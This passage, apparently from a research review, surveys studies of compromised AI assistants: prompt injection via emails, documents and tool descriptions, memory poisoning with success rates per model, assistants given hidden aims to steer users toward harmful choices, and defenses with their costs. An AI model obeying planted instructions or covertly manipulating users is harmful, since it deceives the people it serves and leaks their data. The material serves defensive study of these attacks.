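Evidence on writing style is weaker. LOLCopilot showed only that software can attempt to imitate a victim's style. None of the experiments here gave a model someone's old emails and tested whether friends could spot the fakes. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants mentioned style in 46 percent of their explanations, as often as they mentioned personal relevance. They trusted messages that matched their workplace's usual tone and distrusted stock phrases, flattery and greetings that didn't suit their colleagues (one participant was suspicious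 of a message that opened with "Cheers").

Those comments suggest that a bad imitation could expose an attacker, but the messages came from strangers or departments. Jagatic and colleagues fooled 72 percent of their targets without imitating each friend's writing style. A familiar name may be enough for a short message with a link. Style probably matters more when the attacker wants something unusual, such as money, or has to keep up a conversation with someone who knows the user well.

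### From a click to a loss

Most people lose nothing by following a link. Some click because they believe the message, others because they are curious or want to check it. In a Braunschweig study, 14 people who had clicked the link in an automated personalized email were asked about their motives, and curiosity scored much higher than avoiding trouble. The link led to a training page, so the study could not show how many of them would have entered a password.

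Heiding and colleagues write an attacker's expected revenue from one email as a product:

*expected revenue = money gained per victim × probability of a click × probability that a click leads to a payment*

They found no credible estimate of the last term, so they substituted the rates at which clicks lead to sales in ordinary online marketing, which range from 0.6 percent for property to 7.9 percent for food and drink. They used an industry estimate of $136 for the money gained per victim.

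Those figures allow an estimate of what personalization was worth in Braunschweig. The gain of 3.6 percentage points over generic AI mail is 36 extra clicks per 1,000 emails. Those clicks would bring in between about $30 and $390, and personalizing the emails would cost about $30, so an attacker would break even on personalization at the low estimate and earn back about 13 times its cost at the high one. The calculation also assumes that people who click on personalized and generic emails are equally likely to pay, which could be wrong in either direction. Someone convinced by a message about their own project may go on to enter a password, while someone who was only curious about a conference may close the page.

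Jagatic and colleagues measured whether people submitted valid passwords, which is closer to harm than a click because a password can give an attacker access to an account. Many accounts now also require a second proof of identity, so a password alone may not be enough. However, a hijacked assistant may be able to cause harm without any click, by giving its user false bank details.

The benefit of a higher click rate also depends on how many people could let the attacker in. If a click from any one of 50 employees is enough, and each decides independently, then at the Braunschweig rates for people with public information, generic AI mail would succeed 97 percent of the time and personalized mail more than 99 percent. Studying the employees would hardly be worth the effort. If the attacker needs the finance director to click, personalization raises the chance of success from about 7 to about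 10 percent, so the attack would still usually fail.

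## Do people notice when their own assistant works against them?

People usually have good reason to trust their own assistant's answers. If they rarely notice when something is wrong, an attacker can deceive them without knowing much about them. Knowing the user might help if people do notice, because the attacker then has to be subtle.

### Nine tasks with a compromised assistant

Li, Dai and colleagues tested this in *Are You Sure?* (2026) using HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with working email, documents and code. They recruited 303 people online, most of whom already used AI daily or frequently. Each person did three of nine tasks, with a different assistant for each, and every task contained an attack.

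In five tasks, the attacker had tampered with something the assistant read. In one, hidden instructions in a patient's depression questionnaire made the assistant report a dangerously high score. Three attacks concerned memory. One assistant recommended a malicious software package because of a false guide in its knowledge base, another followed an email's instructions to send out personal information and delete the evidence, and a third copied a mention of a user's recent heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking. In the last task, a tampered tool description made a travel assistant add $10 to a competitor's fare.

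Participants then answered whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the assistant's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. By that measure, 8.6 percent noticed when they saw only a disclaimer at the start, 20.0 percent when a small warning accompanied every answer, and 25.0 percent when an alert interrupted their work and they had to acknowledge it. The share who correctly described the attack was lower, at 2.7 percent with the disclaimer and 17.2 percent with the alert.

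Li and colleagues present the 8.6 percent as a share of participants, but it is probably a share of task attempts. They also report that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 percent, noticed an attack, apparently meaning in at least one of their three tasks. That is too many people if the three rates are shares of participants. A rate of 28 percent is less alarming than 8.6 percent, although a real attacker may need to succeed only once.

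The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes. The methods section puts 101, 103 and 99 people in the three groups, but the results tables have 183, 60 and 60, and the appendices do not explain the difference. The results suggest the second set is correct, because the overall rate of 14.1 percent works out only with those sizes, and the alert group's rates for single tasks (such as 15, 40 and 50 percent) are consistent with groups of 20 people. Random assignment to three equal groups would almost never put 183 people in one of them. If the researchers added people to the disclaimer group at another time, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

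With either set of sizes, the rise from 8.6 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 20 and 25 percent could be.

A larger gap in the design is that no participants worked with an honest assistant. People sometimes find honest answers odd too, and without knowing how often, we can't tell how much of the 8.6 percent was detection rather than general unease. In the sample questionnaire, the question about whether anything seemed odd also comes two questions before one that discloses the manipulation. Anyone who read that disclosure for one task may have been more suspicious when answering about the next.

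### Technical experts and absorption in the task

Technical experts were slightly worse than other participants at noticing attacks. In the disclaimer group, experts noticed 6.8 percent of attacks and the others noticed 9.6 percent. None of the experts in that group noticed the malicious software package, compared with 8.1 percent of the others. Experts also noticed a smaller share of attacks in the other two groups.

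Li and colleagues think that people become too absorbed in the task to pay attention to security. They also suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the assistant's output but don't question how the assistant produced it. One user trusted the AI "to get the logic right" and checked the code only for simple mistakes.

The explanation is plausible, but the finding about experts is weak. The paper gives no significance test for it, and a gap of 2.8 percentage points could easily be chance in groups of this size. It is safer to conclude that expertise gave no visible protection than that it made people worse at noticing attacks. The result for education is clearer, with people who had a master's degree or doctorate noticing fewer attacks than people with less education (4.6 against 10.7 percent).

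Absorption can't explain every miss, since some attacks left little to see. A user who didn't know the competitor's real fare had no way to spot the extra $10. But when the cover-letter assistant wrote "Universität" in an English letter, only 6.3 percent of people in the disclaimer group reported anything odd. Knowing that a task was risky did not help much. Participants rated the false medical report as the most serious of the nine attacks but noticed it 7.3 percent of the time.

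### What the warnings changed

Only 24 percent of the people who got the opening disclaimer noticed it. The interrupting alert worked much better for some tasks than for others. It raised the rate from 6.3 to 40 percent for cover letters and from 9.8 to 50 percent for web searches, but only from 7.9 to 15 percent for travel and from 9.3 to 15 percent for email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Rereading a letter takes a minute, but comparing travel options properly means collecting the fares again. These figures are rough because the alert group had only about 20 people per task.

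The alert is also an unrealistically good warning. It appeared when the assistant's output was suspicious, which gave participants a strong hint that there was something to notice. A product able to recognize bad answers so reliably could withhold them. Even with this hint, people reported nothing odd in three-quarters of the attempts.

Although reminders and alerts were meant to make people less trusting, those who saw them and still missed the attacks often trusted AI more afterwards, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Such a warning might help a compromised assistant if the user sees it, finds nothing wrong and stops looking.

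None of the HAT-Lab assistants knew anything personal about the participants, who had never used them before, so the study measured trust in an assistant but didn't directly test tailored deception. But if people already miss a generic attack in 91 of 100 attempts, personal knowledge can hide it in at most nine more. It could still make people more likely to act on the lie, but Li and colleagues measured only what people noticed.

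### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people three decisions each, either financial (116 people) or emotional (117). The financial decisions included choosing a fitness tracker, and the emotional ones included how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that probably didn't exist or a cheap device with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again.

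All the assistants used GPT-4o. One was neutral. Another secretly aimed to steer people toward a particular harmful option, and earned points when it succeeded. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as flattery and false urgency. When asked at the end for their overall impressions, some participants mentioned signs that the assistant was trying to influence them.

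| | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: decisions that shifted harmfully | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: people who mentioned influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: decisions that shifted harmfully | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: people who mentioned influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

(The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 62.3 percent with the hidden aim and 35.8 percent with the neutral assistant. The detailed results support those in the table.)

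The list of tactics made no difference to the harm. It may have made the financial assistant easier to catch, since 11 people caught it with the list and five without, but that difference could be chance. Nobody asked participants directly about influence, so more of them may have suspected it than said so. Still, 87 percent of those who discussed purchases with the second assistant called it helpful.

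The customer-service experiment of Jiang and colleagues used invented customers, so it could not show whether an assistant with a hidden aim can change what real people prefer. Sabour and colleagues show that it can. Their numbers probably overstate how easily this could happen outside an experiment, because the participants were choosing for an invented user, whose needs they read from a card, and lost nothing by choosing badly. They also counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a "harmful shift", so some of the people counted were choosing badly before the assistant said anything.

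The experiment can't show whether knowing the user made an assistant more persuasive, because every assistant, including the neutral one, had the results of the participant's short personality test. The researchers also looked for traits that made people easier to steer, which an attacker could use to choose victims. Lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful shifts in the financial domain. But they examined more than 20 characteristics in each domain, so about one or two such links would be expected by chance.

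### More manipulation without more success

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. These were larger than the company's separate five-day relationship study. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly argued for one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. A control group read cards that favored one side.

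The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side had switched by the end. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Investment | Public policy | Health supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 35% | 31% | 46% |
| Model with a hidden goal | 62% | 46% | 41% |
| Model told to manipulate | 65% | 49% | 55% |

Compared with the cards, the model did very well on investments (odds ratio 3.44) and poorly on health (1.42). DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), says that the AI was least effective on health. This is true relative to the cards, but the comparison needs care because the health cards were unusually persuasive. They presented fictional reviews from other users, whereas the investment cards had analysts' arguments. When told to manipulate, the model changed the minds of 65 percent of people about investments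 and 55 percent about supplements, a much smaller gap than the one between the odds ratios.

The health assistant also seems to have performed worse. Participants found it more repetitive, less knowledgeable and less helpful. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on medical topics made it follow its instructions rigidly. If so, a fraudster with a less restricted model might do better.

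Participants in both studies could spend real money on their choices. In the investment study, they could keep a small bonus or stake it on the strategy they had chosen. About 62 percent of those who had talked to the manipulative model staked some of it, compared with 52 percent of those who had read cards. In the health study, about 10 percent gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement, regardless of what they had seen.

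In the policy studies, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when given only the goal of persuading. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. In the other domains, explicit instructions to manipulate helped on some measures, most clearly in getting people to switch supplements. Opinions changed less in conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt. Akbulut and colleagues could not tell whether those appeals put people off. The model may instead have used them when someone was already resisting. Another AI model counted the tactics, and it agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time on difficult cases.

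A user who watches for pressure and scare stories will miss a compromised assistant that politely presents one side of the case, and that assistant may do as much damage as one that uses those tactics. Ratings from the investment studies suggest that many people did miss it. On a five-point scale, participants gave the secretly biased model 3.8 for making their best decision its main priority and about 3.5 for being balanced.

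These results all come from a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot, and King warns that they do not necessarily predict behavior outside the laboratory. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and US on most measures, so the laboratory results may not carry over between countries.

### Following advice that seems wrong

Noticing something odd doesn't protect users who carry on regardless. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) observed this in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*. They asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a work laptop with the help of a security chatbot. The chatbot gave mostly good advice on the first three tasks. Then, without telling the participants, the researchers switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a very short password or leaving the disk unencrypted.

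Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. In all, participants completed 16 of the 30 compromised tasks the wrong way.

People tended to accept the chatbot's bad advice when it fit what they already believed. Most trusted its recommendation to run several antivirus programs at once, so that one might catch what another missed, and one person called it "a smart move". The programs actually interfere with each other, but the advice fits the sensible idea that two defenses are better than one. Most people distrusted the advice to turn off the automatic screen lock, because it is easy to picture a stranger sitting down at an unlocked laptop. Passwords were an exception, as some people accepted the chatbot's claim that the familiar advice to make them long was outdated.

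People often followed the chatbot's instructions even when they distrusted it. One participant, who had no experience with firewalls, had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but followed them anyway. Another said they disliked and distrusted AI but also opened the firewall as instructed. Participants seem to have judged the chatbot partly by whether it was right about where buttons were. One person's trust rose after the chatbot correctly explained where to find the screen-lock setting it was telling them to turn off.

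Even the people who rejected the chatbot's advice did not conclude that someone had tampered with it. One thought it favored convenience over security. That was a reasonable guess, since the version without tampering also made mistakes, such as suggesting a 30-minute wait before locking the screen. When assistants often make innocent mistakes, users have little reason to treat a strange answer as an attack. They may ignore that answer and still rely on the next one.

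The study had only 15 participants, so its proportions mean little. The setting also encouraged obedience because participants had no internet access, the task instructions told them to ask the chatbot, and the researchers were watching. But the study is useful for showing that people can doubt an assistant and still do what it says, because most of the other experiments would count those people as having noticed. Lit and colleagues also suggest that an attacker who knew what a user already believed about a subject could choose a lie that fitted those beliefs.

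### Would long acquaintance help?

Nobody in these experiments had used the assistant for more than about an hour. Someone who has relied on one for two years might trust it more, but might also know it well enough to notice when it behaves unusually.

Some evidence suggests that as people use an assistant more, trust would make them less likely to notice attacks. In the HAT-Lab study, a teacher who used to think that AI output needed double or triple checking decided that "this was just fine" after three tasks, all of which had contained attacks. Anthropic's testers, described earlier, caught fewer dangerous commands the longer a session went on. In the relationship study, people felt closer to their chatbot each day whether or not it remembered them. In Sabour and colleagues' study, harmful shifts seemed to become more common as participants worked through the three emotional situations,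 but the trend was not statistically significant (P = 0.06), and there was no similar trend for the financial situations. Frequent users of AI were no better at noticing HAT-Lab's attacks than occasional users.

On the other hand, people who thought an assistant's output didn't match their expectations noticed 24 percent of HAT-Lab's attacks, compared with 7 percent for everyone else. This is partly circular, since spotting an attack would itself make the output seem unexpected. But new users have few expectations of an assistant, and they would form them with experience. Experience also brings disappointments, and people who had, or might have had, earlier trouble with AI noticed about twice as many attacks as people who hadn't (9.5 percent compared with 5.0 percent).

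Users also know their own lives better than most of these participants knew firewalls. Ruth, the garden designer in the invented example, hesitated because her accountant, Colin, had never changed his details so late before. But she knew this from dealing with Colin, not with the assistant. A user who knows their assistant well might notice a sudden change of tone, but an attacker can plant a false memory without changing the tone. Developers also change their models so often that users get used to their assistants behaving differently.

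Using an assistant for a long time probably makes people trust it more, and helps them spot an attack mainly when the assistant lies about something they know from other sources. This is a guess based on short experiments. An attacker who can read the user's files could also avoid subjects the user knows well.

### Testing new and experienced users

Long-time users could be better at telling good answers from bad ones and still catch fewer attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new users question 20 percent of false answers and 10 percent of honest ones, while experienced users question 15 percent of false answers and only 3 percent of honest ones. Psychologists measure the ability to tell the two apart as

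*sensitivity = z(share of false answers questioned) − z(share of honest answers questioned)*

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The new users score about 0.44 and the experienced users about 0.84. The experienced users are better judges, but they have become so trusting that more false answers get past them. An experiment that recorded only the attacks people caught would miss the improvement in their judgment, and one without honest answers, like HAT-Lab, couldn't measure it.

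To test whether the length of time people have used an assistant affects how well they notice deception, researchers could give participants the same new assistant and randomly assign them to be misled either in the first week or after six months. Participants would agree in advance to one harmless deception at an unknown time. Half would get a false answer about their own affairs, such as the date of a dentist's appointment, and half would get one about something they would have to look up, such as a museum's opening hours. The researchers would record whether people questioned the answer, checked it elsewhere or acted on it, and compare this with how they responded to a similar true answer.

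With about 200 people per group, a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 20 to 10 percent in the share who question the false answer. Keeping those people in the study would be harder, because people who distrust an assistant tend to stop using it. Those who remained after six months would be more trusting than the original group, even if nobody's trust had changed. Paying everyone to stay would reduce that problem, but it would also keep people who would normally have quit using the assistant and been safe from it.

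## Can attackers gain lasting control of an assistant with memory?

Users miss most false answers, but an attacker who loses control when the conversation ends has little time to give one. Planting a false memory in the assistant could give the attacker another chance to mislead the user whenever the memory's subject comes up. Several research teams tested such attacks in 2026 and reported success rates close to 100 percent. Most of the highest rates are for a single step of an attack, and the attack succeeds only if every step works.

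### Five steps from a hostile email to a false answer

The assistant has to read the hostile content, store something from it, keep what it stored, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. The chance that all this happens is a product:

*chance of success = P(read) × P(stored) × P(kept) × P(retrieved) × P(acted on)*

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so their product is the chance that every step succeeds. With invented values of 80, 60, 90, 50 and 70 percent, that chance is only about 15 percent, even though no single value looks low.

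That is the chance for a single later conversation. If the user returns to the subject in five conversations, the attack gets five tries at the last two steps, and the chance of at least one success rises to 38 percent (if the tries are independent). It can't rise above 43 percent, the chance that the first three steps all succeed, however many conversations there are.

### Storing the false memory

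*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, each containing an attack meant to make the assistant store a false memory about its user. Of the 700 test cases, 500 targeted the assistant's conversation, for example by inventing a user preference, and 200 targeted an agent's actions, such as which tools it used.

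| Model | Stored, conversation | Stored, actions | Acted on after retrieval, actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

These storage rates are for assistants that write their own memories. When a separate program wrote them, GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0 percent for conversation and 46.5 percent for actions. The rates also depend heavily on the attack. With a cruder attack from earlier research, GPT-5.5 stored the conversational memories in only 4.2 percent of cases, but DeepSeek still stored them in 79.0 percent.

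Some kinds of memory seem harder for attackers to change. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which keep standing instructions in files they read at the start of a session. In early trials, the researchers found it difficult to use outside content to make the agents overwrite those files. They gave no success rate, and went on to study what happens when a hostile instruction is already in the files.

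### Keeping it and bringing it back

Whether an assistant retrieves a stored memory depends mostly on what the user asks. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a program that selects memories retrieved a false memory for 90 to 98 percent of requests on a related subject, but for 3 to 18 percent of unrelated requests.

In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) tested how long a planted instruction stays effective. Their simulated email assistant reads one hostile email and stores an instruction from it. The assistant acts on the instruction only when the user mentions their finances, health, legal affairs, tax or identity documents, and then emails the details to the attacker. The attack steals information rather than persuading anyone, but it must complete the same first four steps as a deception would.

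After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded in 100 percent of tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85 percent on GPT-5 mini with the most vulnerable memory designs. On GPT-5 mini, the rate was 15 percent when the assistant kept a simple list of facts about the user. Each rate appears to be based on 20 test cases (four for each of the five subjects), so 85 percent would mean 17 successes.

The attack's success depended partly on the order of the harmless sessions, and it didn't decline steadily as sessions passed. Piet and colleagues tested an assistant that kept its conversation history in its context, shuffling the 100 harmless sessions 20 times. The attack always worked in 14 of the orders and worked much less often in the other six.

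Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did find some fading in *MemHarmBench*. Once Claude Code, running on GPT-5, had stored a hostile rule, it followed the rule 70 percent of the time in the next session and 60 percent after four unrelated sessions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 62.5 to 50 percent. The two studies used different attacks and agents, so they don't settle how quickly a typical false memory loses its effect.

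An assistant can also recognize a hostile instruction and leave it in place. Gadgil and colleagues planted a rule telling agents to recommend a particular credit card. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed the rule, and in one published example it warned the user and offered to delete it. Yet the rule remained in the file at the end of nine out of ten trials. If the user later switched to a weaker model, that model would read the same rule. GPT-5.5 recommended the card in all ten single-session trials.

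### Acting on it

Pulipaka and colleagues found that agents carried out the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 percent of cases for related requests, depending on the model, and in 6 to 17 percent for unrelated ones. The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* describes the higher range as a share of successful injections, but the full paper counts only cases in which the assistant had also retrieved the memory.

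When requests were related to the false memory, attacks on agents' actions succeeded over the whole chain in 3 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model, and attacks on conversation succeeded in 41 to 74 percent. When requests were unrelated, neither kind of attack succeeded in more than 5 percent of cases. A user who never raises the subject of a false memory is therefore fairly safe from it.

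*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the assistant's reply must not reveal the attack. Its test, WhisperBench, delivers one hostile email among ordinary ones and asks a related question in a later session. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the attack met every condition in 87.5 percent of 56 cases when the agent checked the mail in the background, and in 75.0 percent when the user had asked it to. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4 and 48.2 percent.

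The choice of cases inflates these figures. Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 cases, put each false memory directly into an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 in which it changed the agent's behavior. If the attack would have failed in all 92 excluded cases, the 87.5 percent figure would fall to about 47 percent. A language model also judged whether each reply revealed the attack, so the study doesn't show what real users would have noticed.

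When the user's request also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, the attack's success rate on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0 to 1.8 percent. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9 percent of cases, but its replies usually revealed the attack. The user would then have to read the report, understand it and delete the memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Anthropic's own agent software, still stored the memory without revealing it in 23.2 percent of cases.

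MemHarmBench gives a more complete account of what the user would see. OpenClaw and Claude Code, each tested with two models, stored hostile rules from outside content in 75 to 92 percent of cases. They then followed 59 to 76 percent of the stored rules. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 50 to 63 percent. The test favored the attacker, because the user's task told the agent to adopt the working conventions it found, and an agent that hadn't stored the rule got a second request.

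In 56 percent of the cases with a stored rule, the agent made the attacker's choice, finished the user's task and did nothing that looked odd. In one example, an expense summary was complete and tidy but named the wrong recipient for the money. This is close to what happened to Ruth, the garden designer in the invented example, except that the attacker did not need to control the assistant at the time.

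### Where knowing the user helps

Most persuasion experiments tested whether personal facts make an argument more convincing. In memory poisoning, such facts could also help an attacker choose a false memory that the assistant is likely to retrieve. Someone who knows that a user is about to renovate a kitchen can plant a memory about a trusted builder, and the user will probably trigger it within weeks. In a separate experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents stored a hostile rule 25 to 30 percentage points more often, and adopted the attacker's choice 20 to 25 points more often, when the option the rule promoted fitted the user's task.

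An attacker can often guess what a user will ask about, because nearly everyone eventually asks about money, health or tax. The *Trojan Hippo* attack relied on those subjects without using any knowledge of the individual. Private knowledge would matter more to an attacker with an unusual aim, such as turning a finance director against a particular supplier.

It might also help a hostile message get past the assistant in the first place. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested how email agents handle phishing that makes a dishonest request in ordinary language. Six agents recognized every phishing email taken from older public collections and complied with none. The researchers then used the agents' responses to improve new emails. Of nine further agents tested on emails of this kind, four recognized fewer than 10 percent and complied with more than 45 percent. The risk varied greatly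 between models, and Claude Sonnet 5, one of the original six, caught every email in the comparison across agents.

Agents caught urgent requests more often than requests that seemed to continue existing work. In the survey of American workers, a real coworker and project similarly made phishing more convincing, but here the work was invented. The agents saw one message at a time and had no older mail to check it against. An assistant with access to the user's mailbox could look for the project, so an attacker might need to know about a real one. Nobody has tested this yet, because Tan and colleagues used small batches of emails and scored the agents' chosen actions and draft replies.

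### Four defenses and what they cost

Piet and colleagues also tested four restrictions on memory or on what the assistant may do after using it. They measured usefulness as the average success rate on seven kinds of harmless task. The ranges below cover the different memory designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, after 100 sessions.

| Restriction | Attack success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 74–99% |
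| Store only what the user wrote | 5–10% | 75–89% |
| Store nothing from a session that read email | 0–5% | 54–71% |
| Cut each memory to 80 characters | 20–85% | 59–89% |
| Block sending after contact with outside content | 0% | 51–71% |

An assistant that stores only the user's words forgets its own earlier answers, such as a study plan it wrote for the user. With one memory design, this restriction cut success at tasks that needed those answers from 95 to 25 percent. The averages in the table hide this serious loss and make the restriction look like the best trade-off. The researchers also could not apply it reliably to an assistant that writes its own list of memories.

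The last restriction uses labels to track whether a session has read email or retrieved a memory that came from such a session. If it has, the software refuses to send anything. Piet and colleagues proved that this stops the theft whatever the model does. The restriction also stops the assistant from replying to an email it has just read, which is a large part of why people want an email assistant.

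That proof doesn't cover attacks that deceive the user. A false memory could still lead the assistant to give its user a false account number, because doing so requires no outgoing message. The restrictions on storage would be more useful against deception, because they keep the hostile content out of memory.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in people's assistants. In 60 days of email traffic, its researchers found 50 different prompts for doing this from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. Many were behind website buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.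 Free software made the buttons easy to add.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. The rule of storing only what the user wrote is also weak against this method, because the planted request arrives as if the user had written it.

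The companies aimed this commercial bias at anyone who clicked, without needing to know who the person was or what worried them. But an assistant might personalize it later. If its memory lists a financial website as the best source and the user asks about their debts, the assistant could fit that website's advice to everything it knows about the user. The company would then get a personalized recommendation without seeing the user's data.

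Criminals have also targeted memory files. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Snyk on a campaign in which malicious add-ons for agents altered memory files so that the attackers' changes would last. The theft of one user's OpenClaw files, described earlier, is another real case. Researchers have demonstrated lasting attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini too, but Piet and colleagues note that developers have typically patched the flaws soon after such demonstrations surfaced.

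Neither Microsoft nor any of these research teams documents a case in which an attacker controlled someone's assistant and used what it knew about that person to deceive them or their contacts. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that this has never happened, because such an attack could be hard to recognize. A victim might remember only that the assistant gave bad advice, and a bank would see a payment that its customer had approved.

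### From test agents to current products

Laboratory rates probably overstate the risk from a single hostile email to a random user. The tests ensured that the assistant read the email, and usually that the user later asked the kind of question the attack needed. Piet and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the assistant's standing instructions and memory design. Their attacks developed against GPT-5 mini succeeded 0 to 70 percent of the time when used unchanged on the larger GPT-5, depending on the memory design.

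Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who sends a million emails, and one who cares about a single target can keep trying. Attackers can also adapt to a defense. Pulipaka and colleagues found that improved standing instructions cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false conversational memories from 95.0 to 6.2 percent. After they adapted the attack to those instructions, the rate rose to 64.6 percent on Kimi K2.6 but stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

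They also tried attacks on the ordinary web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. But they chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these figures don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

The software around the model also affects whether false memories are stored. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false conversational memory in a setup that imitated ChatGPT's, but fewer in setups like those of Claude and Gemini. OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, a month after the study appeared. The new version's background note-taking resembles the setup in which Pulipaka and colleagues measured lower storage rates, but this is only a loose guide to how often the new version would store false memories.

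Most of the tests used models that developers have since replaced. One exception is a smaller experiment in MemHarmBench, in which Claude Haiku 5.5 viewed web pages containing a hostile instruction inside an image. In a later session, it chose what the attacker wanted in 40 percent of cases, compared with 2.5 percent after a clean image. The problem therefore persists in at least one newer model, but that model is small and may be a poor guide to the strongest ones.

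### Will agents always be open to prompt injection?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that better models can't completely solve the problem by learning to ignore instructions in other people's messages, because useful agents have to act on what other people tell them. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if that is true, but if it is false, the email is an attack, even though it contains no hidden command.

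Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one honest and one not. Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts. Since it can't tell the situations apart, *p* is the same in both:

*rate of carrying out the attack + rate of refusing the honest request = p + (1 − p) = 1*

If an agent falls for only 10 percent of the attacks that look identical to honest requests, it must also refuse 90 percent of those honest requests. More intelligence doesn't help if the agent lacks the information to tell them apart.

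The conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. The proof doesn't show that such pairs always exist, and an agent may escape the problem if it can check the claim, for example by looking for the approval in the company's records, requiring a digital signature or asking its user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this and say that defenses are not futile. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work more independently, which is plausible, but the proof doesn't estimate how common. The argument is much weaker for a bank transfer, which one phone call can verify, than for a routine reply. Asking the user is less reliable than it sounds, because people approve many dangerous requests.

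In the same paper's experiments, an email assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent unauthorized replies in under 1 percent of cases when the emails were fixed in advance. When a second copy of the model wrote the emails and could revise them after each failure, it eventually succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios by misleading the assistant about what its user had authorized. The best of those emails, reused without changes, worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 percent of cases.

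Knowing more about the user's affairs can help an assistant refuse unauthorized requests. In another experiment, a user delegated a limited set of tasks, and a colleague then asked for something outside that set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 percent of these requests when it had no history, but only 7.0 percent when it had seen earlier, legitimate requests from the same colleague. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2 to 24.5 percent. An attacker who can write to the assistant's memory could reverse this effect by planting a false history in which the user has always allowed such requests.

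## Would limiting the context an assistant can use reduce the harm?

An attacker who hijacks a train booking can't exploit the user's medical history if the assistant never sees that history while booking trains. Limiting context this way is the most direct way to stop attackers from exploiting personal information. But it makes assistants less useful, and it removes only the advantage that attackers gain from that information. If the skeptics are right that this advantage is small, even a perfect limit would prevent little deception, although it would still stop private information from leaking.

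### Contextual integrity

Most research on assistants uses contextual integrity to decide which information each task may use. According to this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* because older ideas of privacy gave poor answers about surveillance in public places. Her *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* lists five parameters of a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or with consent.

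Suppose a user has chest pains, suspects anxiety but fears heart disease, and asks an assistant for help describing the pains to a doctor. Three months later, the user asks the same assistant to book a flight to a conference. If the assistant mentions the pains to the airline, the five parameters compare as follows.

| | Message to the doctor | Message to the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user |
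| Type of information | Chest pains | Chest pains |
| Sender | The assistant | The assistant |
| Recipient | A doctor's office | An airline |
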